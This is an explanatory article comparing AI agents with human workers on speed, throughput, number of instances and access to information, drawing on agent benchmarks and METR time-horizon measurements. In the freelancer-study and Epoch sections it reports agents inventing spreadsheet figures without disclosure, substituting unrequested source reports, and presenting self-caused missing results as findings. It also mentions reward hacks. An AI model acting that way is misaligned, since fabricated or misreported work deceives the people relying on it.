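# Comparing AI agents with people in speed, volume of work, numbers and access to information

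## What it means to compare AI agents with people

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions with little or no help from a person. Most agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Used alone, such a model only returns text in response to what someone types. An agent runs the same model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and information about the current state of the task, such as a web page, a folder of code or the last error message. The model picks an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. The loop ends when the model returns a finished result or somebody stops it.

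Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it, and every turn of an agent's loop requires at least one round of inference. An instance is one running session of an agent. Thousands of instances can run the same model at once, which has no human equivalent.

Agency comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tie it to how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. So the same model can be a stronger agent in a company where it sends emails and pays invoices than in one where it only drafts emails.

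### Speed, volume, number and access

Whether AI agents are "ahead" of people depends on which quantity is being compared. Latency is the time one task or response takes. Throughput is the amount of work all instances together finish per unit of time. Number means how many instances run at once, or could run, including any copies an agent might make of itself. Access to information covers what an agent can look up, how much of that it can take in, and whether it can use it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Agentic Inequality*, a paper on who stands to gain from agents. They point out that an agent's speed and its access to tools and databases "need not move together", and they treat the number of agents a user can run as a separate advantage.

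An agent can complete nearly all of a set of tasks and still need more steps and more time than a person. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate the individual parts of a screen interface. In one set-up, the model Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. The quickest configuration took 3.7 times as long as the matched human reference. The slowest, the small model GPT-5 mini working from the pixels of the screen, took 21.5 times as long, at 71.8 seconds per successful task, which implies a little over three seconds for the person.

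If a company runs N instances side by side, and each takes L seconds per attempt and succeeds with probability p, their combined throughput is N × p / L tasks per second. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 48.9% of tasks, so about 44 instances would match one person who never fails, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. With 440 instances, the company has ten times the person's throughput but is still 21.5 times slower on any single task. The extra throughput helps with a backlog of ten thousand forms, but not with a customer waiting on the phone for one task to finish.

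Much of the delay comes from repeated planning and checking. In *OSExpert* (2026), agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on harder desktop work. They typically wrote a new plan at every step, took one action, and planned again once the screen had changed. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that calls to the model for planning and checking made up most of the waiting, and that late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Agents also used more steps than people in *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of office software, with 1.5 to 3.3 times as many on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

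The formula overstates what large fleets can do, because it assumes that tasks are independent and that instances don't repeat each other's work. Sharp and colleagues note that when agents are very alike, their outputs increasingly overlap and the returns to adding more can fall steeply.

### A proposal to count freedoms

In early 2025 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, tried to put all of this on one scale. The user, a self-described newcomer who writes as ank, called the idea a "simple physics" of agent safety in *on static nature of intelligence*.

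The physics has four parts. Time of operation is how long an agent runs, and ank would allow only short bursts started by a person, with something like a self-destruct timer. Volume of operation is the space in which agents act. ank would keep them out of remote islands, Antarctica, the underground and outer space, and ideally set the volume to zero. Speed is volume divided by time, and the worst case is an agent that could alter every atom in the universe in an instant. The fourth part is the number of agents. Software copies itself quickly, while a child takes about 18 years to raise, and ank expects no more than 10 billion people.

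ank also compares the "freedoms" of agents and people. ank pictures the future as a branching tree of choices, in which every agent, human or artificial, is the sum of the choices it holds, and a branch that one agent takes is closed to the others. ank expects trouble if the combined freedoms of all AI agents ever exceed those of all people. The freedom that counts most is keeping all knowledge in one's head, which ank thinks agents can do and people can't. Agents can also copy themselves almost instantly, while people can't enlarge their brains. ank put agents at 10 to 50% of the way to parity, but called the figure a "wild guess" and admitted that a proper count was still needed.

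This leads ank to conclude that agents should be as slow as possible, and preferably static. People would walk through the knowledge inside a model as they would through the world of a video game, and only people would act.

This is a better list of things to watch than it may sound, because running time, speed and number are all real differences between agents and people. The problem is the units. Volume means physical space, and software takes up barely any. An agent that moves money between continents occupies the same racks of chips as one that is writing a poem. Dividing volume by time to get speed adds another problem. If an agent affects some fixed volume and its running time is cut from an hour to a second, its "speed" goes up 3,600-fold, so the short bursts that ank recommends under one heading count as dangerous under another.

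Freedoms have no agreed unit. Sending an email could count as one freedom or as one for every email that could be written, so the total depends on how finely the choices are divided, and the tree gives no rule for dividing them. There is also no agreed way to weight the freedom to copy oneself against the freedom to vote when adding them up. The list also mixes what an agent is able to do with what it is permitted to do, and these often differ. An agent may have the skill to delete a database but not the password. The concept of affordances in Bengio and colleagues partly overlaps with freedoms and is easier to use, because an engineer can list the actions open to a given agent.

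Even a perfect count would not establish the conclusion, because danger doesn't obviously begin at parity. One agent with one badly chosen permission could do more harm than a million agents that summarise meetings. Bengio and colleagues make a serious scholarly case for AI that doesn't act. They mention some of the same controls as ank, such as narrowing what a system can do and keeping it from planning far ahead, and they list the ability to run many instances in parallel among the advantages that could make an agent superhuman. But their case rests on how training can give agents bad goals and doesn't require adding up freedoms.

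Each of ank's quantities does have a stand-in that someone could measure.

| ank's quantity | A measurable stand-in |
|---|---|
| Time of operation | Hours an agent works before a person steps in |
| Volume of operation | Actions per day across all instances, with a list of the accounts, files and machines the agent may change |
| Speed | Clock time to finish a set task at a set quality |
| Number of agents | Instances running at once, or the number that existing chips could run |
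| Freedom to hold all knowledge | Share of questions an agent answers correctly within a set time and budget, from a fixed collection of documents |

Hours of unattended work are easy to confuse with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an agent completes with a given probability. The two differ because an agent may take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person a day. There is probably no good proxy for the total of freedoms, and a set of separate numbers serves the purpose with less pretence.

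For knowledge, at least, Zheng and Meister (2024) give a figure for people. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they calculate that a person who absorbed information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. No person or model holds all knowledge. A model retains only an imperfect record of its training text, which is one reason agents search and read as they work.

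### Which people, and under what conditions

A claim that an AI agent is better than a human is incomplete unless it specifies which human. Researchers call the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions a human baseline. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an AI agent needs to compare it with the median worker in that job. Someone worried about agents helping with weapons needs a comparison with experts, since the danger lies in supplying skills that few people have. An AI company that might automate its own research should compare agents with the whole organisation, including its meetings and division of labour. A claim that people as a whole could lose control of AI needs something like humanity as the baseline, and no one can test that directly.

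*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is a sensible baseline for general ability but a poor one for programming or surgery, where most such adults would score near zero and an agent could "pass the human level" and still be useless to a professional.

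Giving AI agents and people the same conditions is also harder than it sounds. Zheng and Meister mention that programs may play people in tournaments of the video game StarCraft only if the organisers limit them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. This limit is fair for comparing strategy, but it prevents the tournament from showing who would win if the programs played at full speed.

Human information rates show how much hangs on such choices. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in one yes-or-no decision, so that n bits pick out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Zheng and Meister start with a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, or about 10 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, and the typist therefore works at

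2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

If all 32 keys on a keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits and the same typist would score 50 bits a second. The lower number is better because typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text, and they slow down sharply when asked to copy random letters. Tests that don't involve typing give similar rates. A record-holder inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the rate was 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

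Estimates for speech are higher. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues studied 17 languages, and CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports their calculation. Each syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, but speakers of the denser languages produce fewer syllables per second, so the rate is about 39 bits a second in nearly every language. Zheng and Meister list that figure in their own table but put listening to an English talk at only 13 bits a second. The two figures differ because they count information differently. At 1 bit per character, a five-letter word carries 5 bits, no more than the least dense syllable in the linguists' count. The lower estimate assumes that listeners can predict much more of what is coming.

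Both published figures check out, but they measure different things. The figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. Reading reaches 28 to 45 bits a second in the same table, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey of such measurements, marks the 10 as contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits per second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) give a lower estimate in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They measured how accuracy fell as they varied the uncertainty and duration of what people saw on a screen, and estimated that the mental process that decides what gets attention handles 3 to 4 bits a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the 10 for conscious tasks but, in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*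 (2025), objects that counting unconscious activity such as walking could give far higher rates. The calculation excludes such activity on purpose. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains why most clearly, using the example of typing, where hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder does not. Choices can be counted this way only when the task is fixed, which is not the case for ank's freedoms.

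The comparison depends on the baseline. At three quarters of a word per token and 5 bits per word, a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second, nearly twenty times the typist's rate. Matching a firm of a thousand typists would take about 53 instances, and matching eight billion people, all typing at full speed, would take more than 400 million. People can't close the gap by doing several things at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel", the mismatch between the brain's slow output and its vast sensory input wouldn't be so large. Why people can't is unknown. A thousand instances do have something like a thousand thoughts in parallel. But this arithmetic ignores the quality of the text, so it doesn't show that 53 chatbots could replace a thousand-person firm.

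### Four tests for a measure

That last failure is one of validity, the degree to which a measure tracks the thing it stands for. A well-known argument about machine speed has the same weakness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) notes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons. He infers that, all else being equal, AIs could "think" at least a million times faster than people, so that each second would give them the equivalent of 11 days. But all else is far from equal, because a model needs an enormous number of chip operations to produce one token. The agents that lost to a person with a mouse in *ComponentBench* were running on such chips. Human speed can't be inferred from the speed of the parts either. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits a second, while a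 single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the behaviour of the entire person. A prediction of human speed based on the cones would therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred million.

A measure should also be repeatable, meaning that another team that follows the same method should get roughly the same number. Often the method isn't reported. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Without knowing the time limit, nobody can tell whether the model was faster or whether the people would have scored higher with another hour. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only when the makers explain how they obtained the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),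 a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important difference between the human test and the AI one. Even with good reporting, a ratio can vary. The 5-to-50-fold delay in *OSExpert* depends on the difficulty of the tasks, chance, and how many attempts the testers allow before cutting an agent off. ank's 10 to 50% isn't repeatable, because a second person drawing up a list of freedoms would have no reason to arrive at a similar figure.

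Prediction is a harder test of a measure, and the one people most often skip when they measure agents. With a good measure, you can predict something about the world outside the test, such as whether a project will finish sooner or whether a firm will need fewer people. The human rate of 10 bits a second does reasonably well here because it leads to a prediction that could prove wrong. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do as well. The implants they review are consistent with this so far, but the support is weak because the devices are new and their users are paralysed. One implant decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the typist's rate. An agent's lead in tokens per second supports no comparable prediction until someone links it to a finished piece of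 work.

Measures used to compare agents with people can also be gamed. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Token counts are easy to inflate with wordy output. Step counts are not much safer. One of the tools in *ComponentBench* can bundle up to four clicks or keystrokes into a single step, which makes an agent look more efficient next to a person without reducing the number of clicks. Clock time on a fixed task is harder to game, though a developer can still train on the task. The pressure is greatest when a measure serves as a limit, because every developer near the limit then has a reason to look for a way around it. A cap on the number of agents, for example, would reward developers who ran fewer and bigger ones.

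## Agents and workers timed on the same jobs

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) observed 48 freelancers and four agents doing the same work, which makes it possible to compare how long each took.

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and picked 2,131 computer-based tasks across 287 occupations. Five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) covered 71.9% of the daily activities in those occupations. The researchers left communication and decision-making for others to study. They then chose 16 jobs to represent the five skills, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description for new graduates and designing a company's landing page. Most of the jobs came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm. A program scored each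 finished job at several checkpoints.

For each job the researchers hired three people through the freelancing site Upwork, all of whom had relevant training and were working in the field. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands, which the researchers ran once with the model GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4.

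A recording tool logged every mouse and keyboard action by the freelancers, along with a screenshot. The freelancers averaged 5,831 actions per job when each keypress counted separately, and 981 after the researchers merged runs of keypresses and scrolls. Agents averaged 33.8. ChatGPT Agent and Manus don't expose their full logs, so the researchers inferred their actions from what appeared on screen, and the times for those two are accurate only to the minute.

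The freelancers did much better work.

| Skill | Freelancers' success rate | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |
| All jobs | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% (Manus) |

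The engineering scores partly reflect access rather than skill. Agents often got stuck setting up software or launching servers, and ChatGPT Agent had trouble getting into the test websites.

A busy manager could easily miss some of the failures. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another agent struggled to extract numbers from the company reports it was given and went online to find different reports. In data analysis, agents miscalculated in 37.5% of cases, probably because they misread the instructions. Freelancers sometimes did more than the job required. Two of the three who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

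### Fewer actions, and a slower rate of action

On jobs that people and agents both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. As ratios:

1 / (1 − 0.883) ≈ 8.5 times faster

1 / (1 − 0.964) ≈ 28 times fewer actions

If a freelancer needs 100 minutes and 1,000 actions for a job, the agent needs 11.7 minutes and 36 actions. The agent finishes far sooner even though it takes only about 3 actions a minute, roughly a third of the freelancer's 10.

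This is possible because an agent can write a whole program in one action. A person typing a short phrase and an agent writing an entire file each count as taking one action. The agents used programming in 93.8% of cases, even for slides and logos, which most people would make by dragging things around on a screen. At a coarse level, the workflows of agents and people shared 83% of steps, nearly always in the same order.

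The ratio of actions, however, depends heavily on whether the human logs are merged. With the unmerged logs, agents took about 170 times fewer actions than people and acted at about a twentieth of their rate, although the work was the same. Merging the logs doesn't change the ratio of times.

Restricting the comparison to joint successes excludes cases where an agent was quick because it gave up early or invented the answer. This makes little difference to the result. Over all attempts, agents took 88.6% less time and 96.6% fewer actions, so early exits don't explain their speed. But the restriction also selects the jobs that agents are good at and leaves out the time lost on the others, and a client doesn't know in advance which kind a job is. The 8.5 figure is therefore the agent's speed when it succeeds, and in this study the average agent's success rate was under half.

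### When agents have to click

Agents lose much of this advantage when they have to work through a graphical interface. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they expect a novice to finish in under 30 seconds. Their benchmark, OSWorld-Human, adds human step-by-step solutions to the 369 desktop tasks of the earlier OSWorld benchmark. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps each task needed, checked each other's answers, and carried out every solution to confirm it worked. They also made a second version that counts a series of actions as one step if the person doesn't need to look at the screen again between them, such as clicking on a box, typing and pressing enter. For spreadsheet tasks, this cut the average solution from 13.2 steps to 4.5.

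The first version of the paper, in 2025, reported that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The 2026 version raises this to 2.7 to 4.3 times, but it derives the new range from an efficiency score that also penalizes failures. Each successful task scores the number of steps a human needed divided by the number the agent took. The researchers then reduced the average according to how much of the step limit the agent used on tasks it failed. The best agent completed 41.4% of tasks and had an efficiency score of 15.6%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.7. With grouped actions the score was 9.6%, which gives 4.3. If the failed tasks had used half the step limit on average, the reduction alone would have halved the score, and the successful runs would have needed only about 1.3 times the human steps. The older range is probably closer to what most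 readers would take "more steps" to mean.

The human baseline is also much harder to beat than the one in the freelancer study. Wang and colleagues counted everything that real workers did, including wrong turns, while the students wrote down an ideal route for a task whose answer they already knew. This difference in baselines explains some of the gap between "28 times fewer actions" and "several times more steps", and the difference between writing a program and clicking explains the rest.

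Agents have since become much faster at clicking. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran current agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took an average of 90 seconds per task. The human reference score on OSWorld is 72.4%. Neither this team nor Abhyankar and colleagues timed people, but the latter estimate that an expert takes a couple of minutes on such tasks, so the best agents may now be about as fast as people.

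Part of the gain comes from taking several actions each time the agent looks at the screen. Astra needed about six rounds of action per task, still more than the 2 to 4.5 grouped steps in the students' routes. When the researchers limited it to one action per round and used a higher reasoning setting, the score stayed at 91.6% but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

Speeding up one part of an agent can slow down the whole. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and desktop, which cut the time spent processing actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds, because screenshots now arrived before windows had finished opening and the agent had to wait and take another. Reducing a model's reasoning can also make it slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated far fewer tokens on its low setting than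 on its medium one, but it kept repeating actions that didn't work and took 492 seconds per task instead of 268. Longer jobs remain slow. Astra needed about 15 minutes per task to score 75% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the original benchmark.

### Raw speed and delivered speed

All the times so far measure raw speed, which is how long the agent takes to produce something compared with how long a person takes. The client experiences delivered speed, which is measured up to the point when somebody has a result they are willing to use. It therefore also includes the time people spend checking the agent's work and redoing what they reject.

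Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, propose a simple way to count this. Their benchmark, which OpenAI released, consists of work products from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, engineering designs and spreadsheets. The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. In the simplest scenario, an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough:

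expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time a person needs for the job, and w is the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts. Take a job that needs 420 minutes of human work, 5 minutes of model time and 60 minutes of review, with half the outputs rejected. The raw speedup is 420 / 5 = 84. The expected time is

5 + 60 + 0.5 × 420 = 275 minutes,

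so the delivered speedup is 420 / 275, or about 1.5.

The measured inputs were less favourable. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task and reviewers took 109. The table's last column is for an expert who keeps asking the model until an output is good enough.

| Model | Outputs rated better than the expert's | Raw speedup | Delivered, one try | Delivered, repeated tries |
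|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Ranking the models by time saved reverses their order by raw speed. GPT-4o was the fastest but would have slowed its users down, while GPT-5 was the slowest and helped the most. An expert saves time only if model time plus review time (M + R) is less than w × H, which with these inputs means that reviewers must accept more than about 27% of the outputs. Model time makes little difference, since an instant answer from GPT-5 would have raised its delivered speedup only from 1.12 to 1.14. Even an instant model that never failed would reach only 404 / 109, or 3.7, if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Any further gain would have to come from quicker review, and how far people can safely reduce their checking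 is a separate problem.

Several of the assumptions disadvantage the models. An output is accepted only if the grader preferred it to the expert's, so a draw counts as a rejection, and every rejection means starting again from scratch. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If an employer rejected only those outputs, GPT-5's delivered speedup would be about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent reviewing a human expert's work, although many firms do review it.

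Other assumptions favor the models. The prompts spell out the whole job, while real work often begins with finding out what the client wants, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The formula doesn't account for the harm from serious errors, though experts rated about 3% of the sampled losses catastrophic. It also assumes that reviewers catch every bad output, which is doubtful when an agent has filled a spreadsheet with invented but plausible numbers. The figures for repeated tries assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, but more attempts won't help if the job is beyond the model.

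The same calculation gives a smaller speedup for the freelancer study. Suppose a person needs 100 minutes, the agent needs 11.4, and the average agent's success rate of 47.3% is the chance that a client accepts the work. If review is free and instant, the expected time is 11.4 minutes for the agent plus 52.7 for a person to redo rejected work, or about 64 minutes, a speedup of 1.6. If review takes the same fraction of human time as in GDPval, the speedup is 1.1. Wang and colleagues didn't measure review, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the client may gain much less than the 8.5-fold speedup.

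Recorded times for experts working with AI give a similar result. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares the times experts took on the GDPval tasks alone and with AI, including the time spent prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time, a delivered speedup of 1.3, which is within the range the formula gives for GPT-5. The experts may have used other models, so the match could be partly luck. The study's raw figures are far larger. Where the open-weight model GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat the AI-assisted expert, it took about 84% less time, or was about six times faster. Another AI model judged the matches, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

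How people use AI also seems to affect their speed. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the entire job were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from about three workflows, and the workers who delegated everything may have been less skilled. In one trial, Manus failed a data analysis job because it couldn't navigate to the right files. After a person collected them, Manus finished the analysis correctly, and the pair took 68.7% less time than a person alone.

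The agents were also cheaper. On average, the freelancers charged $24.79 per job, while OpenHands cost $2.39 with Claude and $0.94 with GPT-4o. The price of one freelance job would cover at least ten agent attempts, though someone would still have to pick out the good one.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, judged agents' work by whether it would accept the same work from an employee, whereas GDPval's graders compared two finished products. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November 2026. None met Epoch's standard, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

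The test grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks to AI agents, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch then gave six models a larger set of 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

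The criteria the agents met may have been the easy ones, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A person who took over this work would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. Fable was given many examples of Epoch's charts to imitate, but the chart it produced was cluttered, while the human designer's was clean and simple.

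Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs. Under GDPval's formula, w would then be zero and using the agents would only add time, but revising a draft can be much quicker than starting over. In the 420-minute example, model time and review take 65 minutes, so repairing every draft would still save time if each repair took less than 355 minutes, about 85% of the original job. If a draft that met 65% of the criteria could be repaired in 35% of the original time, the job would go about twice as fast. If the missing part was the hard part, there might be no saving. Nobody timed the repairs, so we can't tell from Epoch's scores which case is closer to the truth.

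Epoch's standard is strict, but an agent can meet it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The average score therefore understates progress, since Epoch drops tasks that agents have mastered.

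## Time horizons: the length of task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Because human time is a fixed scale, the measure can be used to track how fast agents are improving. Scores on Epoch's test can't, because it drops its easiest tasks as agents master them. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best agents had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

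### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. Each must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

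METR hires people to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed at it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours.

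Each agent attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Software and METR staff flag suspected reward hacks, runs in which the agent gets a passing score without doing the work. Several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones:

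p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half.

Take an agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so log₂(1/4) = −2 and

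p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 77%.

A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance drops to 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = 4 hours × 2^(−ln 4 / 0.6) ≈ 48 minutes.

So an employer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five can give it tasks only a fifth as long. At a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result.

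"Half the time" could also mean either that an agent has an even chance on every task of a given length, or that it always completes half of them and never the rest. METR found a mixture of the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Running it again would help only with that last group.

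### What a horizon does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent takes four hours or can run unattended for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they depend on the set-up and the company running the model. An agent could become twice as fast with no change in its time horizon. Time horizons also don't account for cost, unlike the expenditure horizon, which compares agents and people on equal budgets.

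METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### From one hour to 27

On the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the GPT-2 figure. Horizons thus grew about 1,700-fold in six years, or 10.7 doublings, which is close to METR's published rate of one doubling every seven months.

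METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

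| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The models hadn't changed. Most of the difference in their estimated time horizons came from the new tasks and from chance, and METR attributes a smaller part to a switch in the software that runs the tests. The estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

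METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of any statistical choice. Most reasonable alternatives to METR's curve give answers inside the existing confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

The larger suite was nearly too easy within a month. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours. The top of the confidence interval was 98 hours, according to Natural 20's newsletter article *The scariest chart in AI*. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the calculation that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell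 to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

The interval is that wide because the test is saturated. A logistic curve can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks longer than that. Opus 4.6 failed so few that its 50% point had to be estimated beyond most of the data, where a handful of results on the longest tasks could change it greatly. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

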